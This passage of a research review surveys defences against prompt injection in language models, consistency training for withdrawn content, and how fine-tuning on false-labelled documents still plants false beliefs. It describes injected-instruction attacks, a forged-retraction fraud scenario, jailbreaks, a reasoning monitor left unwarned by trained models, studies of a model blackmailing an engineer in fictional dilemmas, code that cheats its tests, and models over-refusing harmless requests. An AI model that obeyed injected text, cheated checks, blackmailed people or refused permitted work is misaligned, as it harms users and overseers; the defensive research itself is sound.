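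This example can't teach the model to discount information, though, because the yoga question contains nothing about omelettes that would give a model reason to change the recipe. StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign all take their injected instructions from randomly chosen other examples, so most of their training data must be like this. Training the shopping assistant to discount the durability claim would require a different kind of rejected answer, one that disobeys the order to recommend Brand A but still ranks Brand A first because of the claim.

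### What the training costs

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SecAlign cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested from 97% to 8% without making the model less useful. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found a much greater loss of usefulness when they applied it to the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Untrained | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, text tasks | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
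| Attack success, tool use | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Tool-use tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Web-browsing tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Difficult science questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

A model trained with SecAlign resisted every attack on the tool-use test but completed hardly any of the tasks. During training, the injected instruction had always come at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In ordinary tool use, that is often the user's request. When a user asked a model trained this way to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, the model returned an empty answer.

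Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injected instructions at the start of the data instead. This change alone raised the share of completed tool-use tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%. The untrained model scored below 84.5% because it often failed to call a tool or kept repeating its calls. Three other models each lost one or two percentage points on the same test.

One test suggests that training a model to ignore commands in data can improve, rather than harm, its handling of text that contains commands. When asked to reword commands without carrying them out, the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 78.9% of the time after Meta-SecAlign training, compared with 19.8% before.

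### Scoring each word

A model can also obey both instructions, giving the omelette recipe and then adding a paragraph about yoga. This answer is neither the wanted one nor the rejected one. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) handles such mixed answers by scoring each token separately.

The model first answers a prompt that contains an injected instruction. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the same prompt without the instruction and scores each token of the answer:

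$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{frozen}}(z_t \mid \text{clean prompt}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid \text{injected prompt}, z_{<t})$$

Here $z_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $z_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. If the model in training gives "yoga" a probability of 0.5 and the frozen copy gives it 0.001, the score is about −6.2, and training makes the word less likely. Words in the recipe get scores near zero or above, so the model keeps them. This method is a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a piece of content.

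Peng and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Qwen3.6-27B. Usefulness in the table is an average over seven tests.

| Training | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Fixed attacks on tool use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 88.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, one score per answer | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 83.0% |
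| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 88.1% |

Defences tested only on fixed attacks generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. Even results for fixed attacks depend on the details of the test. Meta-SecAlign's developers report an attack success rate of 6.4% for the same model on the same benchmark, compared with 28.9% here, probably because the two teams ran and scored the test differently.

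SecOPD's average usefulness matches the untrained model's, but training still did some damage. The researchers examined 46 mathematics problems that the model solved before training but not afterwards. Only four of the failures came from faulty mathematics. In 20 others, the model switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer.

The training also teaches the model to reason as if the injection weren't there. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may therefore get no warning that somebody has tampered with a page.

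### Marking tokens inside the model

Reserved markers show where the data begins, but they don't change how the model represents the words inside it. A model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. The word "recommend" normally has the same embedding whether it comes from the shopper or from a web page.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a vector to each token's embedding to show whether the token came from the system message, the user, outside data or the model's own output. The model learns one vector for each source during training. The team reports average gains in robustness of up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another.

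Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, mark data without adding anything for the model to learn. They divide the numbers in each data token's embedding into pairs and rotate every pair by 90 degrees:

$$(a, b) \rightarrow (-b, a)$$

When a word appears in data, a pair such as (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), while the same word in an instruction keeps (3, 1). The rotation preserves the distances between data tokens, so words with similar meanings stay close together.

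The team then fine-tuned several models on ordinary examples with no injected instructions. ASIDE cut average attack success from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text tasks and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another, compared with models that had only markers and a written explanation of which text was data. Usefulness stayed about the same for most models. The learned lists of Wu and colleagues made little or no difference on average in these tests.

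Both methods mark where a word came from, but not whether a statement is true. After the rotation, the assistant can still read the claim that Brand A's kettle lasts twice as long, as it must to learn anything from web pages.

### The newest commercial models

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a report on the models' safety tests, says that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet recorded on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarizes the card, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, reports that robustness to injections in outside material has improved further.

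The coding test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the success rate of a single attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0041)^{200} \approx 0.56$$

Attempts on the same scenario are unlikely to be independent, so the true share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds could be much lower. But a low success rate per attempt is not enough to protect an agent that an attacker can target repeatedly.

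### What remains after a model disobeys

Tests of attack success can miss other kinds of influence. In SecAlign's main test, the injected instruction was to print a particular word, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer began with that word, so the test would not have recorded a subtler change in the answer.

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) argues that current defences are designed for injections that give instructions, so they largely miss planted text that only makes a false claim. But it also cites a study by Thornton in which planted comments saying that code had passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

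Warnings don't seem to solve the problem. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026) found that a warning in the user's message was ineffective against fabricated evidence. A warning in the system message helped a little, but failed when the evidence was well disguised.

Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, come closest to measuring what remains after a model disobeys. They tested models on audio, images and video containing planted instructions. For audio, they compared the model's probabilities for each next token when it heard the planted speech ($Q$) with its probabilities when silence replaced that speech ($S$):

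$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, S) + \text{KL}(S \,\|\, Q)\right]$$

KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the planted speech makes no difference, $D$ is zero.

ARGUS, a defence that adjusts a model's internal activity as it answers, reduced the rate at which a small model followed spoken instructions from 18.4% to 0.1%. But $D$ fell only from 6.26 to 5.15, and planted speech still disrupted the model's answers. It answered 59.4% of users' questions correctly when the recordings were clean and only 33.1% when they contained planted speech.

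ARGUS did better with other media, reducing $D$ from 1.16 to 0.27 for images and from 3.41 to 0.62 for video. Hong and colleagues' own method, another form of consistency training, reduced $D$ to 0.0095 for audio, and the model answered 60.1% of questions about the altered recordings correctly.

These results don't show whether a model discounts false claims, because the planted instructions asked for unrelated tasks. The high audio score for ARGUS may also come partly from the defence itself, which tries to detect injections and may change the model's answer when it finds one. That would raise $D$ even if the model gave the planted words no weight.

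No study appears to have measured how much an injection's factual claims still influence a model that has correctly disobeyed the injected instruction. To test this with the kettle example, researchers could prepare four versions of the page, containing the instruction, the claim, both or neither, and record how often a trained assistant recommends Brand A.

Comparing the claim-only page with the page that has neither claim nor order would show how much the claim normally influences the assistant. Comparing the page that has both with the order-only page would show its influence when an order is also present. If the claim has less influence alongside an order, the order may have made the assistant more suspicious of it, much as jurors seem to discount evidence when they distrust the motives of whoever introduced it.

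### Authority without reasons

Jurors weigh a judge's reasons as well as the judge's authority, but these training methods teach models a mostly fixed order of authority. Text from a web page ranks below the user's instructions, however persuasive it is, which helps against attackers because they can't gain authority through argument.

Courts have a fixed order of authority too. A witness can't give the jury instructions, so if one says "you must acquit", jurors can easily disobey. They may still believe the rest of the witness's testimony, because the order of authority doesn't determine whose claims they should believe.

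A fixed order could even make a model worse at handling retractions. Suppose the supplier emails, "Please ignore our first quotation." The model may have learned not to follow instructions in outside data, and this is one. If it ignores the sentence, it will keep using the $48,000. It should treat the sentence as evidence that the price is no longer valid. Meta-SecAlign's success at rewording commands suggests that a trained model can still understand such a sentence, but it doesn't show that the model would correct the budget.

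## Training models to answer as if they had not read retracted content

Developers can teach a model to disregard a withdrawn price by training it to answer as if it had never read the price. They run the model on a copy of the supplier file without the $48,000 quotation and record its answer. They then train the model to give the same answer when it reads the full file, which includes both the quotation and its withdrawal. This method applies consistency training, which SecOPD used against injected instructions, to retracted content.

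Experimenters couldn't train a juror this way, because a juror who has heard a confession can't also give the verdict they would have reached without hearing it.

### The target as a formula

The training minimizes the divergence between two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid v, q) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid v, m, w, q)\big)$$

- $q$ is the question, and $v$ is the valid material in the file, such as the contract and the budget.
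- $m$ is the quotation, and $w$ is the message that withdraws it.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid v, q)$ gives the probability of every possible answer from a frozen copy of the model that reads only the valid material. This is the never-exposed baseline.
- $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid v, m, w, q)$ gives the same probabilities for the model in training, which reads everything.
- KL grows when the model in training gives a low probability to answers that the frozen copy considers likely.

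Suppose the question is whether the purchase is over budget. Without the quotation, the model answers "can't tell" 90% of the time, "yes" 5% and "no" 5%. With the quotation and the withdrawal, the figures are 50%, 45% and 5%. The loss is then

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.45} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.05} \approx 0.42$$

If training changes the second set of figures to 85%, 10% and 5%, the loss falls to about 0.02.

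Nobody can list every possible answer to an open question, but sampling avoids the need to. Developers can draw an answer $y$ from the frozen copy and fine-tune the model to make $y$ more likely. On average,

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid v, m, w, q)\big] = \text{loss}(\theta) + H$$

Here $H$ measures how varied the frozen copy's answers are, which training can't change. Ordinary fine-tuning on the clean answers therefore minimizes the divergence.

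*Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) shows that the divergence between two distributions over whole answers is an average of sums over tokens, so developers can also compare the probabilities token by token. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) trains a model by such a comparison, but in the opposite direction, since the version of the model that supplies the target has also read earlier attempts at the problem.

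To make the clean file, developers have to remove every copy of the quotation, as with deletion, but they can do this in advance. They should keep information from an independent source. If the supplier's current price list also gives $48,000, the agent should go on using that figure. *Position* (2026), a paper on removing training data from models, similarly notes that a model retrained without certain documents may still answer questions about them if the same information appears elsewhere.

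The target is the model's usual answer on the clean file, even if that answer is wrong. Matching a wrong answer still counts as disregarding the quotation, but developers may want to leave out files on which the model makes mistakes.

### Training on a user's suggestions

Researchers have mostly used consistency training on hints that nobody had retracted. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice questions and kept its step-by-step answers. They then added a user's suggested answer to each question and trained the model to respond as it had without the suggestion. They picked the suggestions at random, which discourages overcorrection because some were right and a model that always avoided them would get those questions wrong.

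The table shows how many percentage points each kind of hint added to the rate at which the model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it shows how often the model's answer changed. The control model had further training on its own answers to questions without hints. Residual influence (R) is the trained model's figure divided by the original model's, so here it measures the influence that remains after training rather than after an instruction.

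| Kind of hint | Original model | Control | Consistency training | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Order of the answers | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 |
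| Average of all eight kinds not in training | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 |

The model trained only on users' suggestions, so every other row shows how far the training carried over to cases it had not trained on. The control model achieved about a third of the average improvement too, so that third was not due to consistency.

Two of the rows are relevant to search tools that retrieve bad text. The irrelevant fact, for example that option B starts with L, the twelfth letter of the alphabet, resembles an off-topic passage. Training on suggestions removed more than half of its effect. The argument for a wrong answer resembles a false passage, and the training hardly changed its effect, even though the user said they didn't know whether the argument was correct. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model copies flawed steps from the argument instead of simply being drawn to an answer. A withdrawn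 report usually contains reasons and evidence, so it resembles the argument more than the suggestion. Developers who want a model to discount such reports will probably have to train it on them directly.

### Ignoring too much

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to newer models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Besides users' wrong suggestions, they trained on jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get the model to comply. They also tried matching the model's internal activity across the two prompts instead of its answers, so that it learns to process their shared ending as if the hint weren't there.

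| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Untrained | Matching answers | Matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Harmless requests answered, first set | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |
| Harmless requests answered, second set | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |

Training the model to match answers nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks, but the model also began to refuse harmless requests that merely looked harmful. This was probably because the jailbreak training used only requests the model should refuse, so it never penalized refusing too often. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless requests to fix this. They also warn that models trained to ignore irrelevant information might learn to ignore too much.

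Their results also show why the target answers should come from the model being trained. Gemini's score on a general knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when they trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only to 89.1% when they trained it on its own answers.

### A training set with four cases

A model trained only on withdrawn quotations can fail in the same way. It can get a perfect score by ignoring every quotation, and would then ignore valid prices too. To prevent this, the training set needs four versions of each file. The supplier's delivery fee is still $3,000, and the budget is still $50,000.

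| What the file contains | Correct answer | Where the target comes from |
|---|---|---|
| No quotation | Cost unknown, apart from the $3,000 fee | The model's own answer to this file |
| A valid quotation | $51,000, which is $1,000 over budget | The model's own answer to this file |
| A quotation, then its withdrawal | Cost unknown, apart from the $3,000 fee | Its answer to the file with no quotation |
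| A quotation, its withdrawal, then a message reinstating it | $51,000, which is $1,000 over budget | Its answer to the file with the valid quotation |

A model that ignores all quotations fails whenever the quotation is valid or reinstated, and one that permanently ignores a quotation after reading the word "withdrawn" still fails when the supplier reinstates it.

The set also needs files in which the supplier withdraws something else, such as an offer of free installation. Otherwise the model could learn to drop the price after any withdrawal. Files that mention the old price again without reinstating it would also be useful. Guo and colleagues found that such mentions can lead a model to answer with the old value. In one test, a remark explicitly described a value as outdated. Moving that remark closer to the question raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B gave the old value from 14.8% to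 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old value.

R alone is not enough to detect training that has gone too far. Suppose a model uses valid price quotations in 90% of its answers before training and 45% afterwards, but never uses a withdrawn one after training. R is zero, even though the model now uses valid quotations half as often. Models do make errors in both directions. *DeltaLogic* (2026) tested small models on logic problems after changing one premise. Some kept old answers that should have changed, some fell back on expressing uncertainty, and some occasionally changed an answer that should have stayed the same.

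### Training on explicit withdrawals

*Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the four-case set. In it, an agent has prepared purchasing actions that depend on conditions such as a supplier's certification. Later messages cancel some conditions and restore others. The agent must suspend the actions that have lost their support, leave the rest alone and resume an action when its support returns. The targets come from a fixed set of rules, not from the model's own answers, so this isn't consistency training.

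Abouzahra fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 3,000 invented scenarios. Three small models without this training suspended at most 6% of the actions they should have, even though the prompt explained every rule. The fine-tuned versions suspended 46% to 86%.

Some actions had a second, independent source of support and should have gone ahead after the first one failed. The original training scenarios contained no such cases, and the model trained on them wrongly suspended 26 out of 34 of these actions. Three models trained on an enriched set that included such cases wrongly suspended at most one each. The prompt had stated this rule too, with a worked example, but that hadn't been enough. (The models without this training never made the mistake, but only because they hardly suspended anything.)

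When the support for an action they had suspended was reinstated, the enriched models correctly resumed the action in 101 of 105 cases.

Adding examples of a distinction did not always teach the models to make it, though. The enriched set included both permissions that lapse when a higher-level permission does and permissions that are independent of it. The models trained on this set correctly suspended more of the dependent actions than the original model did (26 to 41 out of 55, compared with 13), but kept fewer of the independent ones (6 to 9 out of 18, compared with 12). They seem to have become more likely to suspend actions in general. Abouzahra trained each version only once and changed several things about the scenarios at once, so the experiment can't establish which change caused which result.

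Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to prefer current facts. Patel trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 invented conversations in which a fact changes, rewarding it for answering with the latest value. The model had to answer from its own short notes, without rereading the conversations. On 78 questions about real conversations, its correct answers rose from 7 to 13, a small gain from a single training run. The training always had a current value to reward, so it doesn't cover cases such as a supplier withdrawing a price without replacing it.

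### When a model takes back its own answer

An agent may also have to take back something it wrote itself, such as its note that the purchase is over budget. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied a simpler case, in which a model has just answered a factual question incorrectly. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City might name Hillary Clinton. Yang and Jia kept only the wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked a separate question, such as where Clinton was born. They then let the model continue writing after the wrong answer.

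The models rarely corrected themselves. Llama-3.1-8B took back 26% of its wrong answers on one set of questions and 15% on another. Two other models took back between 1.5% and 13% of theirs.

Part of the explanation is how the model judges its answer at that moment. Yang and Jia trained a probe on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. When they applied it to the models' own answers, it predicted whether a model would take an answer back better than whether the answer was correct. Pushing a model's internal activity toward "incorrect" made it take back more than 70% of its answers, including correct ones, while pushing it toward "correct" reduced retractions almost to zero.

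Fine-tuning on examples that said whether each answer was correct had a large effect on Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Wrong answers taken back | Withdrawals that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| People with a given birthplace and profession, before | 26% | 90% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 85% | 78% |
| Celebrities with a given parent, before | 15% | 77% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 90% | 90% |

The probe's readings also matched the truth more closely after fine-tuning, and changing the model's internal activity as before still controlled what it did. So fine-tuning seems to have improved the model's judgment of its own answers, rather than just teaching it to say "is not the correct answer". But on the first set of questions, the model also took back more correct answers. All these tests used the same kinds of questions as the training.

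Better judgment may not be enough in other settings. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) found that when a routine request contained a factual error, eight models carried out the request without correcting the error 19% to 90% of the time. The paper presents evidence that the models register the error internally but comply anyway.

A model can also admit an error without correcting its work. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged a user's correction in 93.5% of coding tasks but revised their work in only 86.4%. In writing tasks, they revised more often than they acknowledged the correction, so acknowledgement doesn't reliably show whether a model has revised its work. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses a judge to check whether a model's retraction identifies the specific error. This is a sensible test of the retraction, but the budgeting agent's reward also has to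 depend on whether the total changes.

### Forged retractions

The four-case set can't teach a model which people have the authority to withdraw the quotation. A model can get all four cases right by following the latest message about the quotation, whoever sent it, and an attacker can exploit this.

Suppose a supplier has told its customers that it will never change its bank account by email. A fraudster then emails them, "Please disregard our earlier notice about bank details," and gives a new account number. A model that disregards whatever a later message retracts would ignore the supplier's genuine warning when it is needed. This attack becomes more effective as models get better at disregarding retracted content.

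The training set therefore needs a fifth case, in which someone with no authority over the quotation claims to withdraw it. The target is the model's answer to the file with the valid quotation. Genuine and forged withdrawals should have the same wording, so that the model can tell them apart only by who sent them. This requires software that labels the sender correctly, which defences against prompt injection also need.

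Even a correct label doesn't always establish whether a retraction is valid. A journal can retract an article over its authors' objections, so someone other than the person who made a claim may have the right to withdraw it. The supplier's account may also have been hacked.

When the agent can't tell whether a withdrawal is genuine, consistency training has no suitable target. One clean file gives a total of $51,000 and the other gives no total, but the best response is to say that the price is in doubt and ask the supplier. Developers would have to write that response themselves or have another model write it.

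In Abouzahra's scenarios, software marks each message as authenticated or not. An unauthenticated message can't cancel evidence, but an unauthenticated order to stop or to revoke a permission still takes effect. This makes sense if stopping by mistake does less harm than acting without permission, although it also lets an attacker halt purchases with a forged message. The models were also supposed to report illegitimate messages, but each of the four fine-tuned versions missed all 284. The cause is unknown and may be a technical fault. Because the software supplied the labels, the experiment doesn't show whether a model could recognize a forgery from its text.

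### Cases or reasons

Developers can train a model on many examples of withdrawn content, each paired with the right answer. The answers can also explain why the withdrawn content no longer counts, which might help the model generalize to kinds of withdrawal that aren't in the training set.

The best-known evidence for this idea comes from work on a different problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude, Anthropic's model, from doing things like blackmailing an engineer in fictional ethical dilemmas. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

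They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which *users* faced a dilemma and the assistant advised them. This model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its principles, the rate was 19%.

This is only indirect evidence about retractions, because declining to blackmail someone depends on values, while dropping a withdrawn price depends mostly on tracking which information supports which conclusions. The responses with reasons may also have been better in other ways.

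Chua and colleagues provide a small piece of more direct evidence. Training on step-by-step answers reduced the influence of new kinds of hint by 37%, compared with 30% for training on answers alone. But the model wrote the steps without seeing the hint, so they were about the question and gave no reason for ignoring the hint.

The same problem arises when a supplier withdraws a price quotation. An agent that never read the quotation can't explain why it no longer counts, so training a model to match that agent's whole answer also teaches the model not to mention the withdrawal. Developers could instead train the model to match only the final total and let its explanation say that the supplier withdrew the price. To find out whether the explanation helps, they could train one model with it and another without it on the same withdrawn quotations, then test both on another kind of retracted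 content, such as an article.

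## Training on documents labelled as false

In consistency training, the withdrawn quotation is in the prompt, and the model learns only from the answer it should give. A company might try the simpler method of stamping "withdrawn" on every outdated quotation in its email archive and fine-tuning its agent on the whole archive, hoping the agent learns which prices no longer apply. The $48,000 price and the stamp are then both training data. When somebody later asks about the supplier, neither is in the context, so the agent can rely only on what it learned in training.

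Teaching a model with labelled bad examples works only if the model learns the label along with the content. The examples might be retracted articles with their retraction notices, or chats in which an assistant behaves badly, each preceded by a warning not to imitate it. Models often learn the content without the label. When the content is a claim, this is called negation neglect, and the fine-tuned model treats the claim as true even though it was labelled false in its training documents.

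### Six invented claims

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) named the effect in *Negation Neglect*. They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true. They then added several sentences before and after each document, warning that the story was false and that nobody should believe it.

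They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, for each claim and asked it 50 questions about that claim. They included some questions to detect a model that had only learned to repeat the claim. The table shows how often the models answered as if the claims were true, with residual influence (R) calculated as if the warning were an instruction to disregard.

| What the model learned from | Average belief | R |
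|---|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, no warnings | 92.4% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, with warnings | 88.6% | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning, with the true version of events | 39.9% | 0.42 |
| Reading the documents with warnings in context | 15.3% | not available |

The documents raised belief in the claim by 90 percentage points, and the warnings reduced that increase by only four points. Repeating the warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. The other models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, also showed negation neglect.

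The model could understand the warnings perfectly well. When it read the same documents in its context, it mostly rejected the claims. (R is not available for that row because it requires the belief rate for documents without warnings, also read in context.)

### Denials inside the sentence

The wording of the denial mattered far more than the number of warnings. For two claims, Mayne and colleagues wrote new documents that described the claim as a myth and denied it within the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". After training on these documents, belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for the other.

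The 7% came from the claim that Brennan Holloway, a character the team had invented, works as a dentist. The model denied this in its open-ended answers but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank. Training on many sentences that say Holloway is not a dentist had apparently linked him to dentistry, much as telling a model not to think of a white bear keeps the idea active in it. When the team excluded words about dentistry from the text the model was learning to predict, belief in the claim fell to 1.6%.

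The new documents differed from the old ones in more than the position of the word "not". They were about a myth throughout, while the old ones told a false story between two warnings, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. It does make it unlikely that the model was drawing a sensible inference from the warnings, such as that nobody would deny a story so insistently unless it were partly true. "Sheeran did not win" should raise the same suspicion.

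### Fiction labels and warnings about behaviour

Other labels failed as well. Mayne and colleagues tried four, including a statement that the story was fiction and a statement that the claim had a 3% chance of being true. With each label, the average belief of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, rose from 12.0% to more than 97%.

They also fine-tuned models on chats in which an assistant misbehaved, each with a warning that the model should not produce such responses. Not every model learned the bad behaviour, but Qwen3-30B did, most clearly on questions similar to those in the chats.

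Sources differ in how they describe the warnings' effect here. Mayne and colleagues call the rate of misbehaviour comparable to the rate without warnings. The essay *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* (2026) places the same results between those from training without warnings and those from training on good behaviour. Ivanov, commenting on the research, estimates that the warnings prevented roughly 20–80% of the effect. That would put R between 0.2 and 0.8, below the 0.96 for factual claims.

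### Plausible and outrageous claims

An earlier experiment found that disclaimers have little effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on tens of thousands of generated documents for each false claim. The claims ranged from plausible news, such as a golfer turning down a contract, to the outrageous, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. A disclaimer at the top of each document said that someone had inserted the document to make language models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were false.

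Both disclaimers weakened the models' belief in the outrageous claims but had little or no effect on the others. When the researchers asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models detected the disclaimer and answered that they were not, but they did not use this ability while learning from the documents.

The two papers' results for outrageous claims differ somewhat. The claim that Sheeran won a gold medal is surely outrageous, yet the warnings lowered average belief in the six claims by only 3.8 points. Even if that whole reduction came from a single claim, belief in that claim would have fallen by about 23 points. The papers used different models and generated their documents differently, and either could explain the discrepancy. In both papers, labels were less effective at preventing belief in plausible claims. This is a problem for retractions, since an outdated price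 or a retracted medical finding is usually plausible.

### Why reading and training give different results

A model that reads a warning and a claim together can use both when it answers. Fine-tuning on a document instead adjusts the weights to make each word easier to predict from the words before it. Associating "Sheeran" with "gold medal" improves these predictions whether or not the story is true. The warning is absent when the model is later asked about the story, so the warning can help only if the model also learned in training that Sheeran didn't win.

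Models are generally poor at storing consequences in this way. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of fictional celebrities, each with the name before the description. The model had to pick the name that matched a description. It was almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the descriptions, but almost always right when they were all in its context. The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

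Mayne and colleagues ran a two-phase experiment to find the cause of negation neglect, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they trained Qwen3.5-35B on the documents with repeated warnings and on 150 questions about the claim, with answers sampled from the original model. These answers either denied the eruption or didn't mention it.

The model learned to predict the documents and still denied the claim. Its prediction error on documents it hadn't seen fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same drop as when it trained without the extra questions, so believing the claim gave it no advantage in predicting the text. In the second phase, the team dropped the questions and kept training on the documents, and the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose.

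They conclude that training is biased toward representing claims as true, and that weights can fit the documents while denying the claim, but are unstable when they do. This describes the problem more than it explains it, as the team partly acknowledges by leaving the origin of the bias to later work. The instability also means that clean answers, like those used in consistency training, may protect a model only while they remain in the training mix.

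### Asking for the false content

Some prompts do stop a model from absorbing what follows, but they work differently from warnings. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats whose system message set out the false facts, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed this message for testing, the model no longer held the false beliefs. Putting the same request at the top of ordinary documents worked less well.

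Slocum and colleagues think the training's effects were confined to the role of pretender. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a similar account in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They propose that trained behaviour spreads when training changes a persona shared by many contexts, and stays in the context where the model learned it when training changes a persona specific to that context.

A simpler explanation is that the model had less to learn. Training pushes up the score of each word in a document in proportion to how unexpected the word was:

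$$\text{push on the word's score} = 1 - p(\text{word} \mid \text{text so far})$$

If the model gives "Sheeran" a probability of 1% as the name of the winner, training's push toward that name is 0.99. If the prompt already contains the whole story and the probability is 95%, the push is only 0.05. A general warning that a document is false barely reduces the push, because it doesn't reveal which false name is coming.

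An informal experiment by Mayne and colleagues fits this explanation. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and trained the model to reply with the full document, but didn't train it to predict the paragraph itself. The model didn't come to believe the claim at all.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a similar arrangement for the opposite purpose. They wanted a model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt, so they trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by its own tag. When the prompt had no tag, the model could still tell real things from invented ones fairly well, whereas models trained on one false fact without a tag lost much of this ability. The tag may not be the only reason for the difference, because the training also included ordinary requests with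 the original model's answers.

A similar pattern appears when models are trained on examples of bad behaviour. In *inoculation prompting*, developers ask for the bad behaviour during training, for example code that cheats on its tests, and drop the request afterwards. Anthropic found that the prompt has to request the behaviour explicitly, and suggests that the request works by removing the pressure on the model to learn it. A warning increases that pressure, because a well-behaved model would predict good behaviour after a warning, so training on the bad example has to change the model more.

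Even requests don't give complete protection. Ivanov cites a test in which inoculation prompting cut the rate of cheating from 79% to 37%. The rate before training was 0.2%, so about 47% of the increase remained (R ≈ 0.47).

### Objections

Models may never have learned what the warnings in these documents imply, because few web pages are labelled as false every other sentence. Mayne and colleagues tried to teach this by training on labelled documents about many claims alongside documents that plainly described those claims as false. The results were mixed or negative, but the experiment was small and would be worth repeating on a much larger scale, ideally during a model's original training.

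Retraction notices are a more natural test because they already appear at the top of articles. In some rough early experiments, the team found models that repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about the topic, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. This looks like negation neglect outside the laboratory. It could also have a more ordinary cause, since the training text probably included copies of the paper from before its retraction.

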